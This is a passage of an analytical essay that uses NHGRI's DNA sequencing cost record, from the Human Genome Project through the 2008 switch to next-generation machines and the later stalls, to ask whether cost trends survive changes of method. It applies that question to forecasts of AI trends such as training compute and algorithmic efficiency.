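# Do technology cost curves survive changes of method? The DNA sequencing record and what it implies for AI trends

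## What a cost curve is and what a change of method can do to it

A cost curve plots the cost of one unit of a technology's output, such as a watt of solar capacity or a million letters of DNA, against time. For many technologies the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, sometimes for decades, so forecasters fit a line to past costs and extend it. But the method used to produce the output often changes during the period the line covers. Laboratories read DNA one way in 2005 and quite another way by 2010. Is a trend fitted under the old method any guide to costs under the new one? DNA sequencing is an unusually good test case because the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) publishes cost figures from 2001 onwards for the sequencing centres it funds, and the figures switch from one method to the next at a known date, January 2008.

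The question matters for artificial intelligence because many AI forecasts extend past trends. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. The evaluation organisation METR plots a "time horizon" for each major model, the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it completes on half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of that plot, gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. But developers keep changing how they build models. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they now train every major general-purpose model with a technique that was new to most of them only a couple of years ago. Drawing one line through the older and newer models assumes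 that the switch made no lasting difference to the trend, or at least that the next switch won't.

### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

A product that costs $1,000 and gets 26% cheaper every year will cost $740 after one year, then $548, $405 and $300. On an ordinary chart, the yearly drops shrink from $260 to about $105 and the curve flattens out, although the rate of improvement has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the step from $1,000 to $100 takes up as much room as the step from $100 to $10. Each 26% cut therefore has the same height, and the points fall on a straight line whose steepness shows the rate of improvement.

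Any two points on such a line give a halving time, the time a cost takes to fall by half. The yearly log decline is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two costs, divided by the number of years between them. The halving time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by that decline. For the product above, the yearly log decline is (ln 1,000 − ln 300) / 4, or 0.301, so the halving time is 0.693 / 0.301, or 2.3 years. The same arithmetic gives doubling times, so Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth means a doubling every 5.2 months.

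A halving time depends heavily on which points are used to calculate it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of a watt of solar capacity as $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Those two prices imply a halving time of about five years. The average decline they report since 1980, about 10% a year, implies six and a half to seven years. Both halving times are averages over their periods, and one calculated across a change of method can give a rate at which costs never actually fell.

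Some cost curves have no downward slope to extend. Farmer and Lafond found that coal prices varied within a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and that nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive.

### Level shifts, slope changes and S-curves

Suppose a laboratory runs a test by method A. The test costs $1,000 in year 0, and the cost halves every two years, reaching $125 in year 6, when the laboratory switches to method B.

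If B costs $25 in year 6 and its cost then also halves every two years, the curve has a *level shift*, a one-time jump to a new line followed by the old rate of improvement. In year 10 the test costs $6.25, a fifth of the $31.25 it would have cost with method A, and that ratio stays the same afterward. If B instead starts at the same $125 but its cost halves every year, the curve has a *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate of improvement. The test then costs $7.81 in year 10, a quarter of what it would have cost with A, and the ratio between the two costs keeps doubling every two years. Statisticians call either event a *structural break* when the earlier data do not predict it.

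The year-10 costs, $6.25 after the level shift and $7.81 after the slope change, are so close that a forecaster who had only the costs for years 4 and 10 could not tell which kind of break had occurred. By year 20, however, the cost is about 20 cents after the level shift and less than one cent after the slope change.

Straight lines for A and B are a simplification in any case. A single method more often follows an *S-curve*: slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its limits. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting technology with neural networks, ties the stages to circumstances. A young technology serves niche uses and changes slowly; investment and adoption then speed it up; in maturity it runs into performance bottlenecks. With S-shapes, the invented pair might look like this:

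| Year | Method A | Method B | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| 2 | $800 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 4 | $300 | $900 | $300 |
| 6 | $130 | $400 | $130 |
| 8 | $110 | $60 | $60 |
| 10 | $105 | $20 | $20 |
| 12 | $100 | $15 | $15 |

The last column is the *envelope curve*, which the encyclopedia entry *Forecasting, Technological* describes as the overall curve formed by the S-curves of a technology's successive generations. Here it falls from $1,000 to $15 in twelve years, halving about every two years on average, although method A stalled near $100. Research on long-run improvement usually measures the envelope. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses only record-breaking performance across a whole field and ignores individual companies and product generations. It also cites a case in chip-making, optical photolithographic alignment,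 where performance flattened only temporarily.

The same change of method can look gradual or abrupt, depending on how often a laboratory records its costs and when it switches. A laboratory that records its costs every two years would write down $300, $130, $60, $20, a fairly steep, even decline with no visible break. Suppose it records them monthly instead, each method improves at a steady percentage between the dates in the table, and the laboratory switches as soon as B becomes cheaper. Its costs fall from $130 to about $117 over sixteen months, less than 1% a month, and then suddenly start to fall by 8% a month. Now suppose it has just paid for a roomful of method A machines and keeps them until year 8. Its monthly record then has a single drop from $110 to $60, which looks like a level shift. NHGRI's published series uses the older method up to October 2007 and the newer one from January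 2008, so any difference in cost between the two methods at that point appears within a single three-month step.

S-curves are also hard to extrapolate. *Beyond S-curves* points out that the fit becomes reliable only when the curve is far advanced, but forecasts are most useful before that. An S-curve is close to an exponential in its early and middle sections. AI data already show this ambiguity. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, and forecasts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's own curve keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's separate index of capabilities, updated in November 2026, has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so anyone who accepts the two-curve account has to expect either a late plateau or a third curve.

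### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Economists and engineers have since generalised this into a rule about the cost of any technology. In Farmer and Lafond's notation it is

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost at time t, p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when the technology is improving. Taking logarithms turns it into the straight line of the previous pages, ln p(t) = ln p₀ + μt.

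Wright's law replaces the calendar with experience. Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft led to the proposal that cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

p = p₀ · x^ω

Here x is cumulative production and ω is a negative constant. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so with ω = −0.32 it cuts the cost by about 20%. (*Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) writes the law for performance instead of cost, which makes the exponent positive.) The usual interpretation of the law is learning by doing.

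If cost depends on cumulative production, as in Wright's law, subsidising production makes the technology cheaper; if it depends only on time, as in Moore's law, the subsidy has no effect on cost. Telling the two laws apart from past data has proved difficult. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) forecast the costs of 62 technologies from the data available at successive past dates and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind, because production tends to grow exponentially. When cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = ωr. If production grows by 50% a year, r is 0.405, and the ω above gives a μ of 0.13, so cost halves in a little over five years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*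 (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used a different statistical model and also found that the two laws predict almost equally well, with Wright's law having an advantage only when the growth of production fluctuates a good deal.

A change of method might shift a cost curve's level or change its slope, but neither formula has a term for the method in use. Under Moore's law, a level shift is a new p₀ and a slope change is a new μ, and the law explains neither. Under Wright's law, a burst of production after the switch would speed up the cost decline with ω unchanged, so an apparent change of slope over time could be ordinary learning with production growing faster. That explanation could fit many broken trends, but causation also runs the other way, because people buy more of what has become cheap. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it out of their model.

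### How laboratories read DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. A human genome has about three billion bases. The methods behind the NHGRI figures all work on short fragments of DNA, and the sequence of bases that a machine gets from one fragment is called a *read*.

Frederick Sanger's chain-termination method of 1977 reads DNA by interrupting its copying. A technician mixes many copies of a DNA fragment with loose bases and DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds a matching strand one base at a time. A small share of the loose bases are altered. *The sequence of sequencers* (Heather and Chain, 2016) explains that these lack the chemical group to which the next base would attach, so a strand that takes one up stops growing. Because this happens at random, the mixture comes to contain strands of every length. Suppose the new strand begins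 GATCA. Strands that stopped at an altered G are one base long, those that stopped at T are three, at C four, and at A either two or five. An electric field then pulls the strands through a gel in which shorter ones travel faster. Reading the last base of each strand, from shortest to longest, gives GATCA.

Sanger used radioactive labels and a separate reaction for each of the four bases. According to DeTurk's *A Visual Guide to DNA Sequencing*, Leroy Hood's laboratory gave each base its own fluorescent colour in 1986, so one run was enough and a computer could record the colours as they passed a laser. Thin capillaries later replaced the slabs of gel, but each reaction still produced only one read of several hundred bases.

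*Shotgun sequencing* is a way to reconstruct a genome from reads. The laboratory breaks many copies of a long DNA molecule at random points and sequences the pieces, and a computer joins them where their ends overlap, a step known as *assembly*. If one read ends in TTGCA and another begins with TTGCA, they may come from overlapping parts of the genome, or from two distant places that share those letters. Such false matches occur often because large parts of the human genome consist of repeats. Longer reads and more of them reduce the ambiguity. The Human Genome Project, the public effort that completed its reference sequence in 2004, limited the problem by first cloning large pieces of the genome in bacteria and then shotgun-sequencing each piece separately.

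*Coverage* is the average number of times each position in the genome is read, which equals the number of reads times their length, divided by the length of the genome. NHGRI assumes sixfold coverage for Sanger reads of 500 to 600 bases, tenfold for reads of 300 to 400 bases from the 454 machine, an early successor, and thirtyfold for reads of 75 to 150 bases from Illumina and SOLiD machines. A Sanger genome therefore takes about 36 million reads at 500 bases each, while an Illumina genome takes 900 million at 100 bases each.

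*Next-generation*, or massively parallel, sequencing made 900 million reads affordable. Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2017), in *DNA sequencing at 40*, identify the key change as replacing one tube per reaction with a single surface that holds millions to billions of fragments, all washed by one volume of chemicals. In the Illumina version, each fragment is first copied into a cluster of identical fragments, which makes its signal bright enough to detect. The machine then adds fluorescent bases that each block further growth, so every strand in a cluster takes up exactly one. A camera records the colour of each cluster, and a chemical step removes the dye and the block so that the next cycle can begin. The 454 machine, on sale from 2005, offered one kind of base at a time and detected the flash of light that an enzyme produced whenever a strand took it up. The machines that followed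 it produced very short reads at first, about 35 bases in Illumina's case. Short reads are much easier to use when a finished genome already exists, because software can match each read to its place on that reference instead of assembling the genome from scratch. Newer machines from Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore read single molecules without copying them first, and produce far longer reads.

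The change in chemistry also changed how costs grow with output. With Sanger's method, doubling the number of reads took roughly twice as many reactions. Methods that sequence fragments on a shared surface produce more reads from about the same amount of chemicals when the fragments are packed more densely.

The outline of this history fits the S-curve well. Shendure and colleagues describe further gains from Sanger machines as increasingly marginal by 2004, just before the first parallel instruments. *The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research* identifies two periods of rapid development, 1970 to 1977 and 2005 to 2010, with 28 years of gradual progress between them. But during those 28 years laboratories also replaced the dyes, the enzyme, the gel and the way they purified DNA, and Shendure and colleagues report steady cost declines through the 1990s. Calling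 2008 a change of method and the arrival of capillaries an improvement depends on which technique we judge to be the main one. This classification seems reasonable here, because the shared surface changed the cost of making a read, but AI has less obvious cases.

### The AI quantities

A language model is a program with a vast number of numerical settings, and training is the process that sets them. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the settings to improve the predictions. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good ones. *Reasoning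 models* are trained in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers an international scientific assessment, reports that improvements increasingly come from such work after pretraining.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the gains to better algorithms, data and training techniques. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the speed, which correspond to the required compute halving every eight months (Epoch AI), six months (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and seven and a half months (a paper by Gundlach and colleagues).

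Algorithmic efficiency is the only one of these quantities that yields a cost curve in the strict sense, with operations in place of dollars. Training compute is an input, and it can rise because a company decides to spend more. Epoch AI's capability index rises by a constant number of points a year, so it has no halving time. A lesson from sequencing costs may apply more readily to algorithmic efficiency than to the others.

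### Three views of what happens to the trend

One view is that cost trends continue through changes of method, because a new technique tends to take over as improvement in the old one slows, so the overall curve keeps its slope. Another is that changes of method break trends, so data from before a switch don't reliably predict the level or the rate of improvement after it. Farmer and Lafond accept that breaks occur but argue that forecasters can allow for them in the margin of error by measuring how far past forecasts for many technologies missed, including misses caused by breaks.

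## Sequencing costs from the Human Genome Project to today

All three views have to fit the same record, which has two parts that aren't directly comparable. For the 1990s, a few published figures give the cost of a *finished* base, meaning one in a sequence that laboratories have corrected until very few gaps or errors remain. The NHGRI series covers September 2001 to May 2022 and gives, usually every three months, the cost of producing enough raw sequence for one human genome.

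### From ten dollars a base to nine cents

In 1990, when the Human Genome Project began, a finished base cost about $10. At that price the three billion bases of the genome would have cost $30 billion, ten times the project's budget. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the planners had assumed $1 to $2 a base. The project therefore depended from the start on a fall in costs.

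The cost had fallen to about nine cents by 2002, according to NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002), the summary of a workshop that July. It describes the path from $10 as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) also gives nine cents, for November 2002, against an official goal of 25 cents. A fall from $10 to nine cents in twelve years means the cost halved about every 21 months.

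Laboratories changed their machines partway along that line. Until the late 1990s they ran many samples side by side in lanes on one slab of gel. The lanes drift as the fragments travel, so a person or a program has to work out which signal belongs to which sample. Capillary machines kept the samples apart and so removed this lane tracking, which the workshop summary lists as one of the largest costs of the older process. Collins and colleagues recall that the machines were new in 1999 and performed poorly for some months in large-scale use. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock, whereas the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s had read about 1,000 a day.

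The new machines are unlikely to have caused a large, sudden drop in costs, because people at the workshop had lived through the change and still saw a straight line. A modest drop could easily have gone unnoticed. With costs halving every 21 months, a machine that cut the cost of a finished base by a third overnight would put the curve only a year ahead of schedule, which is hard to see with a handful of data points. Any sudden drop was probably smaller than a third, since finishing was slow, skilled work that a faster machine did little to speed up. Collins and colleagues also credit much of the progress to other things, such as better enzymes and dyes, better ways of preparing the DNA, and laboratory software that reduced manual work on the production line.

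### The argument over whole-genome shotgun

Sequencing strategy also changed in the 1990s. The Human Genome Project worked clone by clone, mapping each cloned piece to its place on the chromosomes before shotgun-sequencing it. Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed skipping the mapping. Laboratories would break up the entire genome, read about 30 billion bases from random fragments (tenfold coverage) and assemble the reads by computer. To handle repeated sequences, they would read both ends of every fragment, including long ones of 5,000 to 20,000 bases. Two reads from the same long fragment lie a roughly known distance apart, so they can link the stretches on either side of a repeat. Weber and Myers simulated a chromosome of 400 million bases 100 times, and each time a single linked framework spanned its whole length.

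At an optimistic 30 cents per finished base, the clone-by-clone approach would cost $900 million by the end of 2003. Weber and Myers assumed that raw sequence would cost one cent per base, or $300 million for 30 billion bases. A budget of $130 million a year for three years, $390 million in total, would cover that and leave $90 million for software and assembly. Filling the remaining gaps would add some cost later.

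Green (1997), in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, published in the same issue, argued that a whole-genome shotgun would not save money. Mapping and preparing the clones took less than 10% of the cost of clone-by-clone sequencing, and overlaps between clones added only about 10% to the total. Reading fragments took 60 to 70% of the cost and finishing took 30 to 40%. A whole-genome shotgun would still require the reading, and it would make finishing harder because no laboratory could keep track of some 50 million fragments for finishers to retrieve when needed. Green expected the total cost to be higher than for clone-by-clone sequencing, quite possibly by a factor of two or more.

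The more serious worry was that a whole-genome shotgun would reveal problems only at assembly, after the project had spent most of its money. A laboratory that works clone by clone assembles each piece soon after reading it, so it finds bad data quickly. Green did not find Weber and Myers's simulation reassuring, because they had assumed that overlapping reads would join correctly except inside repeats, and had spread the repeats evenly. Real repeats cluster, and some run to tens of thousands of bases with copies more than 99.9% identical. The method's success with bacteria was also weak evidence, because bacterial genomes contain very few repeats.

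Celera Genomics, founded in May 1998, went ahead with the whole-genome shotgun anyway. According to *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001), it ran 300 machines, produced 175,000 reads a day and finished in nine months with 14.8 billion bases, about fivefold coverage and half of what Weber and Myers had asked for. But Celera combined its own reads with the public project's data, so the result doesn't test the shotgun alone, and *Shotgun strategies* (Weitzman, 2002) reports that three leaders of the public project disputed the company's claim. The argument faded as the method worked elsewhere. The publicly funded mouse project used a whole-genome shotgun to produce a better draft than the first human one (Powledge, *Shotgun sequencing comes of age*).

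The NHGRI series can't show whether the whole-genome shotgun made sequencing abruptly cheaper, because it starts in September 2001, seven months after Celera published its genome. An earlier start would not have helped much, since the series leaves out mapping and assembly, the steps the new strategy changed most. But the two sides' own estimates limit how large the effect could have been. If Green had the costs right, a laboratory that eliminated all mapping and overlap costs would have saved less than a fifth of its costs, or about seven months of ordinary progress. If Weber and Myers had them right, the $900 million would have fallen to something over $390 million, a saving equal to at most two years of ordinary progress. On a logarithmic chart that spans decades, even the larger saving would be a small step.

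### The NHGRI series

In October 2001, NHGRI collected its first formal cost reports from the centres it funds. Its figures do not continue the earlier series, which ends at nine cents per finished base, because they measure the cost of raw sequence, which is cheaper. In September 2002, a megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence cost $3,414, about a third of a cent per base. At that price, sixfold coverage of a human genome would cost $61 million, whereas three billion finished bases at nine cents each would cost $270 million.

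The often-quoted $2.7 billion for the Human Genome Project is an even worse starting point, because it also covered technology development, maps, the genomes of other species and much else. NHGRI estimates that the draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. It estimates that sequencing a second human genome with 2003 methods would have cost about $50 million. A chart that starts at $2.7 billion and continues with the NHGRI figures therefore begins with a steep drop that comes almost entirely from differences in what the figures cover.

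Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the full series of sequencing costs in nominal dollars. The table splits the series into periods where the slope clearly changes, and each halving time is calculated from the costs at the start and end of its period.

| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time | Fall per year | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3m to $7.15m | about 20 months | 35% | Sanger, capillary |
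| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.15m to $7,743 | about 5 months | 82% | Second-generation |
| Oct 2011 – Apr 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | about 4 years | 16% | Mainly Illumina |
| Apr 2015 – Jul 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | (threefold drop) | – | HiSeq X Ten arrives |
| Jul 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | about 5 years | 13% | Illumina |
| Whole series | $95.3m to $525 | about 14 months | 44% | – |

Costs halved every 14 months on average over the whole series, but they did not halve at that rate in any of the periods above. They halved about three times as fast from 2007 to 2011 and about a quarter as fast after July 2015.

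Sequencing costs fell less steadily in the Sanger years than the average halving time of 20 months suggests. They halved about every 20 months until October 2003, almost halved again in the next six months, and then halved every 28 months between April 2004 and October 2007. The abrupt fall may be partly due to accounting, since NHGRI stopped counting major technology and software development in the grant period that began in 2004. The later slowdown looks real and fits what Shendure and colleagues report about Sanger machines by then.

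A rough calculation suggests why. Participants in the 2002 workshop put the cost of a Sanger read at about $2, half of it fixed. A genome took about 36 million reads, which makes $72 million, not far from NHGRI's figure for that September. By October 2007 the centres had cut the cost of a read to about 20 cents, but every read still needed its own reaction, so 36 million of them still cost about $7 million. The participants had expected refinements of the existing process to keep lowering costs for another four or five years, which was about right. They also thought costs could fall a hundredfold within five years. That took a little over six years, and most of the fall came in the final year.

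### A thousandfold fall in four years

NHGRI's January 2008 figure of $3.06 million per genome comes from the 454 machine and is 57% below the October 2007 figure. From April 2008 the figures come from Illumina and SOLiD machines, which produced shorter, far cheaper reads. By October 2008 a genome cost $342,502, about a twentieth of its cost a year earlier, so the cost had halved roughly every three months. Over the next three years the halving times were about five, nine and six months.

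The drop is steep at the start partly because NHGRI switched the curve to the new machines all at once. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the faster fall in costs to about 2006 or 2007. If NHGRI had instead averaged the costs of all the machines in use, the curve would have started to bend earlier and more gently, but the total fall by 2011 would be much the same.

Costs kept falling for four years, whereas a one-time saving would have been over in a few months. One possible reason is that the chemistry described in section 1 let manufacturers repeatedly pack the fragments more densely on the shared surface. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute most of the fall to the machines, but they also credit the centres, which improved their sample preparation, used chemicals more sparingly and gained from working at scale.

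Production figures can help test how much of the fall in cost was learning by doing. The centres had produced about 563,000 megabases by October 2007, counting from the start of the series, and about 491 million by October 2011. Over those four years their cumulative output doubled 9.8 times and the cost of a genome halved 9.9 times, so each doubling of output went with a 50% cut in cost. The same calculation gives about 40% for the Sanger years and 27 to 28% for the two slow periods after 2011. The breaks in the curve are much smaller when cost is measured against cumulative output, as in Wright's law, but they don't disappear.

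However, this should not be read as evidence for Wright's law, because falling costs probably increased output much more than rising output reduced costs. NHGRI's sequencing budget was about $120 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. A centre with a fixed budget produces twice as much sequence whenever the cost per megabase halves, whether or not anyone learns anything by producing it.

Public money helped bring about the change of method. According to the 2002 workshop's summary, no fundamentally new sequencing technology had reached the market, and venture investors had little interest in a market of $50 million. NHGRI then funded the development of technology for a $1,000 genome alongside its production centres. Wetterstrand and LoTempio credit this combination with driving costs down, though Wetterstrand works at NHGRI, which is a reason for some caution. The historian November (2018)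 notes in *More than Moore's Mores* that the institute barely mentions market forces when it describes the speed-up.

The National Human Genome Research Institute's cost chart includes a line for Moore's law, which shows costs halving every two years. In October 2007, at the end of the Sanger years, a genome cost 60% of the amount on that line, a modest lead after six years. In 2009 the geneticist Alan Guttmacher told a conference, "We have put Moore's law to shame," which was fair at the time. By October 2011 a genome cost 1/384 of the amount on the line, but by May 2022 the lead had shrunk to a factor of 149. Since October 2011 the cost has halved every 33 months, slower than Moore's law, even with the 2015 drop included.

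### Why the fall stalled

Sequencing a genome cost $5,901 in April 2012 and still cost $5,731 two and a half years later, in October 2014. Technical limits, scale and market power could each explain such a stall, and each would leave different evidence.

Technical limits explain the Sanger slowdown after 2004 well, but they explain this one poorly. Between April and July 2015 the cost per genome fell from $4,211 to $1,363, as centres brought in Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of ten machines. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the chemistry remained largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. If the same basic chemistry could deliver a genome for $1,363 in July 2015, it was not near the end of its S-curve nine months earlier, and something else was keeping the cost high.

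Scale is a more plausible explanation. The centres produced 326 million megabases in the year to October 2011 and only 299 million in the next, while NHGRI cut its sequencing budget from about $110 million to about $86 million. Salaries, overheads and the cost of machines, which NHGRI spreads over three years, don't fall when output stops growing. The 2015 drop in cost also coincided with a rise in output from 126 million megabases in the quarter to April to 680 million in the quarter to July. But scale can't explain everything, because output grew by almost half in the year to October 2013, yet a genome cost slightly more in October 2014 than in July 2013.

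Supplier pricing is another possible explanation for the stall. NHGRI's cost of a genome is what a laboratory spends, including what the manufacturer charges for machines and chemicals. If Illumina's own costs fell and its prices did not, a laboratory's accounts would show a stall. The circumstances are consistent with this. Illumina's machines soon dominated production at the centres, and a dominant supplier can decide when to release a cheaper machine. At the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the rival 454 and SOLiD machines. A year later Rob Carlson, who has long charted the productivity of DNA technology on the site synthesis.cc (2014), contrasted the steady pace of Moore's law with the uneven pace of sequencing, which he attributed mainly to Illumina.

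The evidence that market power caused the stall is circumstantial. Costs were falling quickly while Illumina was gaining its dominance, so dominance alone did not stop the decline. Designing a faster instrument also takes years, even for a company with every incentive to hurry. Separating the effect of market power from that of development time would require Illumina's own unit costs, which its customers' accounts don't include. Still, the evidence seems good enough to say that the stall came more from the timing and pricing of machines than from any limit of the method, and that a forecaster who took it for the top of an S-curve in 2014 would have been wrong within a year.

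The cost of sequencing a genome fell unevenly after 2015. It was $1,363 in July 2015 and $1,392 in November 2018, ranging from $1,015 to $1,844 in between. It then fell below $1,000 for the first time in February 2019 and reached $606 by May. After that it moved between $454 and $942 with no clear trend. The five-year halving time is therefore an average over two flat periods and the drop between them. Illumina's replacement of the HiSeq X with the NovaSeq series is a likely cause of the drop.

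The last figures also rest on very little sequencing. At its busiest, in the quarter to November 2019, the programme produced enough sequence for about 18,000 genomes at thirtyfold coverage. In each of its last two quarters, it produced enough for about 23 genomes. The May 2022 figure of $525 is the same as February's, and it would be unwise to infer a trend from it. Laboratories had also begun to spend money on longer reads, which the series does not measure and which allow them to assemble a genome without relying on a reference. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality genome assembled this way at about $20,000.

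By the definitions in section 1, the clearest level shift in the record is the threefold drop of 2015, which came without a new chemistry. Costs halved about every four years before it and every five years after. The change of method in 2008 brought a slope change that lasted four years. If costs had gone on halving every 20 months from October 2007, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011 and about $14,000 in May 2022. The actual cost was 168 times lower than projected on the first date and 27 times lower on the second.

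### Prices since 2022

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which republishes it, still ended in 2022 when a copy was archived in December 2025. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace NHGRI's. Many more laboratories now buy sequencing, and manufacturers sell several kinds that differ in read length, accuracy and cost.

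Carlson's charts continue with synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), which bases its newest points for price and productivity on a single instrument, Ultima's UG 100. A run needs only about an hour of human work to start, and the machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at thirtyfold coverage. That is about 2.7 billion megabases a year, more than all the NHGRI-funded centres together produced between 2001 and July 2015. The newest points on Carlson's price curve also come from a challenger to Illumina, as one would expect if weak competition had been part of the earlier problem.

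Carlson's figures are prices, which he gathers from surveys and industry interviews. They don't continue NHGRI's cost curve, because a seller's price may be above or below its cost, and NHGRI warns that companies differ in which steps they include. In 2015, commercial prices for a whole genome were often slightly below NHGRI's cost figures.

The best-documented figure for full cost in 2026, including labour, equipment and overheads, is therefore still NHGRI's $525, which is more than four years old. An updated figure depends on the assumed halving time. A halving time of five years, the rate from 2015 to 2022, gives about $280 for December 2026, and one of 14 months, the average for the whole series, gives about $36.

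## What the sequencing curve counts and leaves out

From January 2008 the centres' figures came from new machines, and NHGRI changed how it calculated the cost of a genome at the same time. It assumed a different coverage and estimated the cost of a different product. If those changes in calculation produced much of the sudden fall, the record is poor evidence of how a new method affects costs.

### From the cost of a megabase to the cost of a genome

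The centres reported what they spent and how many megabases they produced. NHGRI then worked out the cost of a genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The cost of a genome is the cost per megabase times 3,000, the size of the human genome in megabases, times the coverage, which is 6 for the Sanger figures, 10 for January 2008 and 30 from April 2008. In October 2007 a megabase cost $397.09, so a genome cost 397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.15 million. In April 2008 a megabase cost $15.03, so a genome cost 15.03 × 3,000 × 30, or $1.35 million. Over those six months the cost per megabase fell by a factor of 26, but the cost per genome fell by a factor of only 5.3, because each genome now required five times as many megabases.

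The same factor of five separates the two measures in every later comparison with the Sanger years. By October 2011 the cost of a megabase had fallen about 4,600-fold and the cost of a genome 923-fold. NHGRI publishes a chart of each, so two people can quote very different declines for the same machines and both be correct. The formula also helps catch errors in copied figures. The table of genome costs in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* lists $4,046 for May 2016, but the formula gives about $1,170 from the $0.013 per megabase listed for that month. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand give $1,176.

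Shorter reads need more coverage partly because they overlap less and are harder to place. Thirtyfold coverage also makes the newer product better than the sixfold one at finding places where a person's two copies of the genome, one from each parent, differ. At sixfold coverage, a laboratory reads each copy three times on average. If reads fall at random, the chance of missing a given position on one copy is e⁻³, about 5%. At thirtyfold coverage, it reads each copy fifteen times on average, and the chance drops below one in a million.

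The cost per genome is an extrapolation. For most of the period the centres were sequencing chimpanzees, sea urchins, microbes and human exomes (the small part of the genome that codes for proteins) rather than whole human genomes at thirtyfold coverage. NHGRI applied their average cost per megabase to a hypothetical human genome. Human DNA became the majority of their output only in 2009.

Two projects give a rough check on NHGRI's estimates. The dog genome, similar in size to ours, cost about $30 million and appeared in 2005, when NHGRI's estimate for October was $13.8 million. Timing probably explains most of the gap, since the centres worked on the dog while costs were falling and the estimate for January 2004 was $29 million. In 2019 about 2,000 genomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, a survey of human variation, were resequenced at roughly thirtyfold coverage for about $3 million, or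 $1,500 each. NHGRI's estimates that year ranged from $606 to $989. An error of a factor of two is small compared with the fall between 2007 and 2011, when the estimated cost halved almost ten times.

### Which costs went into the figures

The curve covers what NHGRI calls production: labour, administration, utilities, chemicals, machines, the software that runs the production line, submission of the data to public databases, and overheads. It leaves out quality assessment, technology development, new software tools, the management of individual projects, computing equipment, and all analysis after the initial processing, including matching reads to a reference, assembling them, finding variants and interpreting the results.

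Since 2004 the curve has excluded major technology development, and this exclusion matters most for a study of method changes. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the centres counted "incremental" development as production but not "radical" development. Testing new chemistry on an existing machine was usually incremental, while testing a new machine was radical. The curve therefore omits much of what the centres spent on trying out the 454, Illumina and SOLiD machines, as well as the grants that helped to create new technology. A laboratory that had to pay for its own switch would have seen its costs fall more slowly at first, though the difference is probably small. If trials had taken a fifth of the centres' spending in 2008, counting them would have raised that year's costs by a quarter, equivalent to about a third of one halving.

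Leaving out analysis is harder to dismiss, because nobody expects its cost to fall as fast as the cost of reading DNA. Suppose analysis had cost a constant $10,000 per genome, an invented figure that exceeds the cost of the sequencing itself by October 2011. Including it would have added almost nothing to the $7.15 million cost in October 2007 but more than doubled the $7,743 cost in October 2011, so the fall between those dates would have been about 400-fold instead of 923-fold. The effect is far greater in later years. Between July 2015 and May 2022, the combined cost would have dropped by only 7%, whereas NHGRI's figure dropped by 61%.

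The figures are also not adjusted for inflation. US prices rose by less than a tenth between 2007 and 2011, which is trivial beside the 923-fold fall in sequencing cost, but by about a fifth between mid-2015 and mid-2022. Adjusting for inflation shortens the halving time in that later period from five years to a little over four. Farmer and Lafond made this adjustment before using the series.

### A centre's cost and a customer's price

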